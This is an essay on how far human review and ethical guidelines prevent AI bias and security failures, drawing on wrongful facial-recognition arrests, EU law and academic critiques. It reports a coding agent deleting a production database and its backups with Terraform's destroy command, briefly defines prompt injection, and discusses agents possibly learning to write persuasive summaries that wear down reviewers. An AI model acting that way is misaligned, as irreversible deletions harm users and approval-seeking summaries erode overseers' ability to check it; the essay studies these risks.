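# How well human review and ethical guidelines prevent AI security failures

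## What human review and ethical guidelines are supposed to prevent

Human review and ethical guidelines are two safeguards against harm from artificial intelligence. In human review, a person checks what an AI system has decided or is about to do. Ethical guidelines are published principles for the people who build and use such systems. Governments, companies and professional bodies rely on both in the hope of preventing unfair decisions about people, flaws in software, and accidents or attacks that expose or destroy data.

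A recent arrest in England shows human review at work. On 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury on suspicion of a burglary committed 100 miles from where he had been at the time, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, a notice from Doughty Street Chambers, the barristers' chambers handling his claim for damages. Facial recognition software had matched CCTV footage of the suspect to Choudhury's police photograph, which was on file because of an earlier mistaken arrest in 2021. Officers had to decide whether to arrest him, and they looked at the match and agreed with it. A Thames Valley Police spokesperson later defended the arrest by saying it rested on the officers' "own visual assessment", according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Choudhury spent nearly 10 hours in custody, Eastern Eye reported.

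### The two safeguards

The officers were carrying out human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must approve, or can change, an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. The reviewer may be a police officer, a welfare caseworker, a doctor reading a scan or a programmer checking AI-written code. The reviewer may also be an ordinary user of an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps by using tools to do things like run commands or send messages. Many agents show their user an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs.

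Ethical guidelines are principles or codes for building and using AI that carry no legal penalty of their own. Examples include a company's published AI principles and the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists. Statutes are separate, even when they address the same issues. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The two safeguards overlap, since many guidelines recommend human review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls human oversight a "notorious centerpiece" of both guidelines and legislation.

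### Three kinds of failure

A decision is biased when a person's race, sex or other group membership makes the system more likely to make a mistake about them. For example, the British police software was tested at one of its lower settings to see how often it returned a match for someone who was not in the database. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

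A vulnerability is a flaw in software or an AI system that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. Suppose a website takes whatever a visitor types into its search box and pastes it into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of a command can then read or delete other people's records. The best-known vulnerability specific to AI systems is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user.

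A security failure is an event in which an AI system's weakness or action exposes, corrupts or destroys data or systems, or lets an attacker do so. It doesn't require an attacker. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his blog alexeyondata, the engineer Alexey Grigorev described losing a live website on the night of 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud systems according to a file recording what exists. The file was on his old computer, so the agent began duplicating systems he already had. He told it to clean up the duplicates, and then gave it the old file for comparison. The agent loaded the file, which described the real site, and ran Terraform's "destroy" command. This deleted two and a half years of students' coursework along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving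 copy and restored it a day later.

A program can have a vulnerability for years without failing, and it can fail without being attacked, as Grigorev's site did. Bias is different from both vulnerabilities and failures. Someone who is good at noticing an unfair rejection may be bad at spotting an unsafe database command, so evidence that review works for one is little help in judging whether it works for the other.

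### Approving, monitoring and auditing

"Human oversight" covers several arrangements that put the person at different points.

Under approval, the system waits for the reviewer to say yes before it acts, whereas under monitoring it carries on unless somebody stops it. Grigorev was monitoring an agent whose output showed that it would run the destroy command. The plan looked logical to him, and he let it go ahead. A safety driver in a self-driving car also monitors. Approval can fail too, because a person can click "yes" without reading. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval prompts as their number grows.

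Auditing happens too late to change the decision under audit, but it can lead to changes in the system before the next one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, illustrate the difference with radiology. One radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a particular patient, while a system designer monitors performance over many scans and eventually retrains the system. They add that people can monitor fairness between groups across many decisions. This is especially important for detecting bias, because an officer comparing two photographs can judge whether the faces match but can't tell from them that the software goes wrong a hundred times as often for Asian faces as for white ones.

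*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) also lists oversight at design time, before the system makes any decisions. Human-in-the-loop review, as defined above, includes approval and monitoring that lets a person step in before the output takes effect, but not design work or auditing.

Naming a person as the decision-maker doesn't guarantee that a person really makes the decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment tools by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager formally decides every case, the ICO counts the red rejections as fully automated decisions.

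### What a reviewer needs

According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective reviewer must meet four conditions. The person must be able to change what happens ("causal power"), know enough to recognise the risk and how to avert it ("epistemic access"), control their own attention and actions ("self-control"), and want to do the job properly ("fitting intentions"). All four are necessary. For example, an alert and well-meaning reviewer can't stop a system if the stop button is broken.

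In a workplace these conditions come down to five things: information, competence, time, authority and a reason to use it.

Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photo on a fake ID through facial recognition software, which pointed to a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in face, build and hairstyle, according to PPC Land. But Fargo detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photos, their police chief said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it. Lipps, who said she had never been to Fargo, spent more than five months in custody.

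Competence is the ability to understand and use the information. Sterz and colleagues leave it out of their formal definition because they consider it something that makes a person likely to meet the other conditions. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of a Basque tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

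The time reviewers need is easy to underestimate. For a design workshop, Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. A reviewer with too little time can't gather the facts, and one who has only a moment to intervene also loses causal power.

The EDPS describes the profiling system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the system, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

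Reviewers also need a reason to use their authority. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS notes that their targets rewarded the number of notices issued over accuracy. Much smaller incentives can matter too. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer may let a doubtful output through if overriding the system means filing a report and accepting the output doesn't.

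A reviewer with all five may still follow the system's output and give too little weight to evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### Counting what review does

A reviewer can err by letting a wrong output through or by overruling a right one. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of correct or safe outputs that the reviewer stops or changes. Both rates also apply to an automatic check, which is software, often a second AI model, that allows or blocks an action without asking a person.

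Neither number is useful alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, says that an exam that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion".

If a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves 10. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 980 correct decisions, that adds 19.6 errors. The total is then about 30 errors, compared with 20 without review. The table shows the same calculation with other numbers.

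| Wrong decisions before review | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | no review | no review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 50% | 2% | 10 | 19.6 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 50% | 1% | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 20 | 100% | 2% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 200 | 50% | 2% | 100 | 16 | 116 |

Review lowers the number of errors only if

catch rate × wrong decisions > false alarm rate × correct decisions.

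The more accurate the system, the lower the reviewer's false alarm rate must be for review to reduce errors. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, the break-even false alarm rate is 10/980, or about 1%. At a false alarm rate of 2%, even a reviewer who caught all 20 errors would barely reduce the total. When the system is wrong 200 times in 1,000, the reviewer from the first example removes a net 84 errors.

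Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's job as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell wrong from right from how readily that person objects. The standard measure of the first is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the reviewer in the example, d′ is 0 − (−2.05), or 2.05. Suppose this person gets no better at telling right from wrong but becomes much more reluctant to object. In the theory's simplest model, the best they can do is catch about 4 of the 20 errors and spoil about 2 correct decisions, leaving 18. Reluctance alone turns harmful review into slightly useful review. Doing better than that takes a better eye, or better information.

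This reasoning treats all errors as equally bad, which is often false. If a wrong decision does twice as much harm as overturning a correct one, the reviewer with a 2% false alarm rate does about as much good as harm. In security the difference can be much larger, because refusing a harmless command usually causes a delay, while allowing a harmful one can destroy a database.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One method is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and see whether the reviewer catches them.

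### From a guideline to a safer system

A reviewer deals with the decision directly, but a guideline can work only through people who read it and then act on it. ACM's 2018 code, for instance, commits members to building secure systems. Four things have to happen for that commitment to protect the website with the unsafe search box, and researchers study them in different ways.

| What has to happen | On the website | Studies that measure it |
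| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone reads the guideline | A developer comes across the code's clause on security | Surveys of whether developers know the code |
| That person decides differently | The developer chooses to fix the search box before launch | Experiments that show the code to some participants only, then give everyone the same written dilemma |
| The team builds differently | The new version no longer pastes visitors' text into commands | Comparisons of software, records or working practices before and after |
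| The system fails less | Attackers get fewer records out of it | Error rates by group, counts of vulnerabilities, incident records |

Counting how many guidelines exist measures none of these. It establishes only that there is something to read.

A good result in one row doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. The developer may decide to fix the search box and then be overruled by a manager who wants to launch on Friday. Incident records cover the outcome people care about, but incidents could also fall because of better tools or fewer attacks, so researchers need a comparison with similar teams that had no guideline. The losses at each step also multiply. If half of a company's developers read the guideline, half of those decide differently, and half of those get the change into the product, the guideline has altered the work of one developer in eight, and those changes may not have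 prevented any failures.

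## The case for human review and published principles

Supporters of human review give four main reasons for it. They expect reviewers to catch errors because a person knows things the system doesn't and makes different mistakes. They also argue that someone must be accountable for a decision, and that the people it affects deserve a hearing from another human being. These last two reasons would still carry some weight even if review corrected very little.

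### Four arguments for review

A human reviewer can seek out information that never reached the AI system. Suppose software is checking a welfare application, and the applicant's income records contradict what she declared or her hardship is undocumented. The EDPS argues that in such cases the software should alert a person and, where necessary, hand over control. A caseworker can phone her and ask. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives a similar example from a school. A teacher talks to a student with consistently poor marks and learns about an undiagnosed health problem, or about younger siblings who need looking after. The teacher can then extend deadlines or arrange tutoring. The argument also applies to security, since an engineer may know that paying customers depend on a database when nothing in an AI agent's files shows it. But a reviewer who sees only what the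 system saw and cannot find out more loses most of this advantage.

Human reviewers may also make different errors from the machine, in which case even a mediocre reviewer helps. Corrêa and colleagues describe police officers who review AI analyses of airline passenger records before deciding whether to investigate a traveller. One reason given for this check is that officers can offset the system's bias.

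Some made-up numbers show why this could work. Take pairs of photographs that show two different people. Facial recognition software wrongly declares a match for 5% of the pairs, and an officer working alone would do so for 20%. The officer is four times worse than the software. Yet if their mistakes are unrelated, only 5% × 20% = 1% of the pairs fool both, so requiring both to agree removes four fifths of the software's false matches. (The officer will also reject some true matches, which is the false alarm problem again.)

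The catch is the word "unrelated". If p and q are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

share of pairs that fool both = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

With a correlation of 0.3, the share rises from 1% to 3.6%, and the officer removes little more than a quarter of the false matches. Some correlation seems likely with faces, because people who look alike tend to fool both the officer and the software.

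The third argument is that human review makes a person responsible for mistakes. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court can't make it pay compensation, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of software that diagnoses disease. If a doctor must confirm each diagnosis, a patient harmed by a wrong one can hold the doctor accountable.

Supporters claim that review gives the patient someone to hold responsible afterwards, which is true even if the doctor missed the mistake. They also claim that a doctor who expects to answer for mistakes will look harder for them, which is a prediction about behaviour and may be false. One objection is that the law could hold the hospital or the software company liable without putting a doctor in between. I think supporters' best reply is that a company can pay compensation, but only someone who considered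 the particular patient can explain why that patient got that treatment. Even then, blaming the doctor is fair only if the doctor had a real chance to decide otherwise. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

The fourth argument is about the person the decision affects. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary on EU data protection law, links the law's limits on automation to human dignity, arguing that nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision". Someone refused a loan by a bank's software should be able to explain their side to a person who can understand it and change the result. Corrêa and colleagues add that a human reviewer can bring empathy, which AI lacks.

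A hearing may lead to better decisions, because the applicant supplies facts that the software didn't have. But many supporters would want hearings even if the software were never wrong, so error rates can't refute their view. Their argument covers only people who can claim a hearing, such as loan applicants, so it doesn't support human review of AI-written code or of an agent's actions.

### The right to a human decision

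EU law already contains a version of the fourth argument. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

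Much depends on how courts read the word "solely". In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

Human intervention under Article 22 often works as an appeal, which can correct only the errors that somebody contests. A rejected applicant may not know that the software made a mistake, and can't easily discover that it rejects one ethnic group more often than another.

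Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed turning its prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), which fears that human intervention would become a formality. The first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its position on the wider package in October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that three-way talks between the EU institutions would follow. The existing Article 22 remains the law until those talks end.

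### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act goes further by requiring organisations to plan for review before anyone complains. Its duties for high-risk systems fall on providers, who develop the systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. The law firm COBALT lists recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement and border control among the high-risk uses, and the Act also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

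*Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign this oversight to suitable people, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

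The table compares these duties with the five things a reviewer needs.

| What a reviewer needs | Provider's duty under Article 14 | Deployer's duty under Article 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Enable reviewers to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output | Follow the provider's instructions for use |
| Competence | No separate duty to train reviewers | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
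| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless it counts as "necessary support" |
| Authority | Enable reviewers to override the output and stop the system | Choose people with the necessary authority |
| A reason to use it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row matters because a deployer could satisfy the wording of both articles and still give its reviewers targets like Robodebt's. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the Act for lacking provisions on how organisations arrange oversight and how long it lasts.

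Article 14 explicitly names automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of it. This is an unusually open acknowledgement of the problem for a law that depends on reviewers, but the duty is only to make awareness possible, and a person can know about a bias and still have it. The Act's general duty on staff training has also become weaker. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but since the 2026 amendment they need only take measures to support that literacy.

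For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act also bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. *Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, explains that a false match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. To limit the burden, it allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and says it may be enough for the system's logs to record both checks automatically.

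The rule's requirement that people check matches separately is important. If each checker accepts 20% of false matches, two independent checkers will both accept only 4%, but a second person who has just heard a colleague say "that's him" may add almost nothing. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the police may be exempt from a safeguard against the kind of mistake that put Alvi Choudhury in a cell. Article 26 still prohibits EU police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because of a match from recorded footage.

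None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Evidence on whether this kind of review works therefore has to come from other settings. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements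 in AI Regulation?* (2025).

The Act treats security mainly as a matter of design. A separate provision, Article 15, requires high-risk systems to withstand attackers who exploit their vulnerabilities. An ordinary programming agent, like the one that deleted Alexey Grigorev's website, normally isn't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't govern its approval prompts.

### What the published principles ask for

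Published principles cover systems like that agent, at least on paper. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One is human agency and oversight. Another is technical robustness and safety, which Recital 27 of the AI Act describes as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance for unlawful purposes, a description that fits prompt injection well.

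The OECD and UNESCO both call for safety and security to be addressed throughout an AI system's life. The 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, call for systems that are robust, secure and safe under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the UN agency's member states adopted in 2021, distinguishes safety risks (unwanted harms) from security risks (vulnerabilities to attack).

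*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) counted the principles in 84 guideline documents. Five principles each appeared in more than half of them.

| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues gave fairness its own row but counted security as part of avoiding harm, so the 60 documents in the harm row don't all discuss attackers. The documents also differed over what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. Two companies can both endorse fairness while one equalises error rates between groups and the other only removes race from its data.

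Defenders can accept all of this and still think the principles are useful. They claim that principles give people a shared vocabulary, guide conduct where no law exists, and prepare the ground for later law.

The shared vocabulary of published principles makes some disagreements easier to have. An engineer who says a product isn't robust against misuse can point to a requirement the company has publicly accepted, instead of having to persuade a manager from scratch that attackers matter.

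Principles can also appear faster than statutes and cover what statutes leave out. Recital 27 of the AI Act still gives them this role, as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct and industry standards. However, companies may not keep such voluntary commitments.

The claim that guidelines influence later law has the best evidence. The expert group's 2019 guidelines listed human oversight and technical robustness, and five years later the AI Act, whose preamble cites those guidelines, made both binding requirements. The link between the two texts is unusually clear, though lawmakers might have reached the same requirements without the guidelines.

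Some people who find today's guidelines too vague still want to build on them. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, complains that guidelines "rarely translate into concrete engineering practices" and proposes measurable thresholds that a system must meet at each stage of development. A principle of fairness, for example, would become a maximum permitted difference between groups, and software could block a release that exceeded it. Catapang gives a plan for testing the framework but no results. Still, the proposal shows how software could help enforce a principle without relying on each developer to remember it.

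### What has to be true

Human review can prevent failures only if reviewers notice errors. Ben Green (2022) disputes that they do in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 such policies. If reviewers notice very little, knowing things the software doesn't and making different mistakes from it will do little to prevent failures. The patient would still have a doctor to hold responsible, and the loan applicant would still get a hearing, though perhaps from someone who can't tell that the software is wrong.

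Reviewers also need the power to act on what they notice. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The case for principles assumes that readers will change what they build, as the developer of the website with the unsafe search box would have to. People who value principles mainly as preparation for law can wait longer for this change, because a later statute may force it. Until such a statute applies, the website's safety depends on what its developer chooses to do.

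## The case that they give false assurance, and the proposed replacements

Critics of human review and ethical guidelines think both can do harm by giving false assurance. An agency that expects a reviewer to catch mistakes may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected, and a government that expects companies to follow their principles may put off passing a law. Some critics propose replacements.

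### Green's argument against human review

Green collected 41 policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or draft laws, and eight are official guidance. The other ten concern risk scores that American courts use on defendants and that one Pennsylvania county uses on families reported for child neglect.

| What the policy requires | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
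| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits or safeguards on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human is enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody has defined it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

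A rule against solely automated decisions changes little in courts or child welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Elsewhere, an organisation can get round the rule by hiring someone to rubber-stamp the output. Green also objects that a right to human intervention after a decision leaves the person harmed to request it.

Green argues that giving the reviewer real discretion doesn't help much either, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad advice and overrule good advice.

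Policies that call for "meaningful" review try to fix this. Green finds that they require reviewers to be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh its output against everything else they know. But reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already overrule the system, and they often do it in the wrong cases. Explanations of how a system works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

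Green's explanation is a mismatch of skills. An agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which Green thinks is harder than making them. General-purpose AI raises the same difficulty. Human experts answer about 65% of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA correctly, while the leading model in 2026 answers about 94% correctly, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026).

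Human review can still help despite this mismatch. An officer who is worse than facial recognition software at matching faces can remove most of its false matches if the two make unrelated mistakes. Checking can also be easier than predicting. An engineer can find out which database a command would delete, but nobody at a bail hearing can look up whether the defendant will reoffend. Green was writing about government decisions, and this part of the argument is weaker when applied to security.

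The rest of Green's argument concerns what happens when a rule requires review that doesn't work. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, on condition that they kept their discretion and didn't let the score determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate or biased, but it approved the tool without resolving either worry because judges were supposed to keep their discretion.

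Green argues more generally that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it. Even perfect reviewers wouldn't satisfy people who oppose any police use of facial recognition, and the reviewers' success would make it harder to argue for a ban.

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, replies that review can work, citing a study of a real workplace where Pennsylvania child welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's wrong recommendations. Green cites the same study but treats it as an exception, so they disagree mainly about how typical it is. Walter also mistakenly lists Green among researchers who would abandon human review altogether. Green says the answer is "certainly not" to remove people and let algorithms run alone.

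Defenders can also reply that Green shows officials point to human review when they justify an algorithm, but not that they would have dropped the algorithm without it. Some might have used it with nobody checking. *Loomis* is Green's best evidence against this reply, because the court made its approval depend on the judges' discretion.

### Who takes the blame

Supporters of review want a person who can answer for mistakes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this person often takes the blame for things they couldn't control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's version the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system.

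One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

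Green recounts that the Detroit police chief similarly blamed "sloppy" investigative work after his officers arrested a man on a false facial recognition match. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, though the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) apply the argument to AI agents. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT, it told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt at any point. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Alexey Grigorev could have stopped the agent that deleted his website, but its plan looked logical to him.

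Elish agrees that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Review can also be useful even when operators are blamed unfairly, since an operator blamed for one accident may have prevented ten others. The objection about unfair blame is strongest against the claim that review provides accountability. The AI Act partly addresses it by placing legal duties on providers and deployers, but a deployer can still discipline its reviewers for failing at an impossible job.

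### How agents may wear out their reviewers

Much of Green's evidence comes from people who review one prediction at a time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make reviewing harder and that "oversight degrades the overseer", making people worse at the job.

An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for approval. The user gets tired and starts taking shortcuts. Programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

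The user also does less of the work that teaches people to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Operators get less practice as machines do more, but they still have to take over in rare emergencies, when skill matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval, and a tired user is more likely to approve a plan if the summary is confident and easy to skim. Training on those approvals could produce agents that write more such summaries, which would encourage users to check even less.

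They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** A search engine gives its user results to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to follow and authorise a plan while it is running.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** These would help, but a user has to read them with the same attention that is already failing.
- **Well-aligned agents won't need supervision.** This assumes advances that nobody has yet demonstrated, and training on careless approvals could push agents the other way.

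The evidence for these claims is uneven. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite on declining skills concerns people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, rather than supervising an agent for months. They call the feedback loop "potential" and don't identify an agent that training has changed in this way. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, come closer to a real workplace with a year-long study of cancer specialists. They argue from it that AI can improve performance while eroding the expertise behind it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also argue that relying on AI weakens people's ability to check its work. Samir Passi is an author of three of the works in this debate, so the agreement among them is less independent than it looks.

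Defenders of review can accept much of this diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues would keep the reviewer, but they recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and deliberately planted errors that reveal when someone has stopped paying attention. If those measures work, the argument supports better-organised review rather than taking routine decisions away from people, which it would support if they fail.

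### The case against principles

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) observes that many AI guidelines have converged on principles much like those of medical ethics, which have influenced how doctors behave. He argues that medicine's principles had this influence partly because of four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to act in the patient's interest. A private company's developers have no such duty to the people their software affects, and their employer answers to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of scandals that led to specific rules, such as the Nuremberg Code on human experiments, which followed Nazi atrocities. Ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases give doctors tested methods for turning a principle into a decision. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, who may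 also lose the licence to practise. ACM can expel a member, but in most countries that person can keep writing software.

Without these supports, Mittelstadt says, shared words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide real disagreements. This complaint applies more to bias than to security. People seriously disagree about what makes a loan decision fair, but hardly anyone thinks strangers should be able to read a website's customer records. The lack of penalties matters in both cases. Mittelstadt's remedies include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

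Defenders can reply that medicine had much longer to develop its rules. They can also point to Mittelstadt's test, under which principles would succeed if they led to a unified legal framework with clear duties to the people affected. The AI Act, which cites earlier guidelines, partly meets that test, but it doesn't oblige a company to put those people's interests first.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions in AI development. He answered, "No, most often not". A company that breaks its principles faces little beyond damage to its reputation, while its developers are under constant pressure to work fast. Hagendorff also suspects that companies publish principles partly to persuade legislators that binding laws are unnecessary.

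His comparison also shows that 15 of the 21 guidelines mention safety or cybersecurity, but only two contain any technical explanation, and those contain little. A developer whose website has an unsafe search box could read most of the guidelines and learn that security matters without learning how to fix the box.

The political part of Hagendorff's argument is now weaker in Europe, where a binding law followed the principles. It may still be right about countries without such a law. His argument about conduct relies heavily on one experiment with ACM's code, and he acknowledges that Google withdrew from a military project after its employees protested. He would rather improve guidelines than abandon them. One of his models for better guidelines is a standard datasheet that shows developers where a training dataset came from and what it is suitable for.

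Munn (2022) is harsher in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calling AI principles meaningless because their key terms are vague, isolated because the industry and its university courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to companies that break them. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but the council would have had no power to stop a project. Munn thinks such efforts are worse than useless because they take money and people away from more effective work.

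Defenders answer that a vague principle can be useful if the guideline also makes developers act on it. Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict mathematically, so no single measure suits every system. A guideline can instead require developers to choose a measure, explain the choice and publish it. A law could address the lack of enforcement by making companies liable if they falsely certify that they follow a guideline.

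Munn's claim about wasted resources is harder to support. He would prefer more work on accuracy and auditing, but 12 of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines already discuss human oversight, control or auditing. A company that saved money on principles might have spent it on advertising rather than on accuracy or auditing.

### Three replacements

Green would move the main decision from the reviewer to the institution. A government agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would first ask whether the use was acceptable, since Green thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned however accurate they become. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.

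| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs much individual judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Algorithm not trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm trustworthy** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

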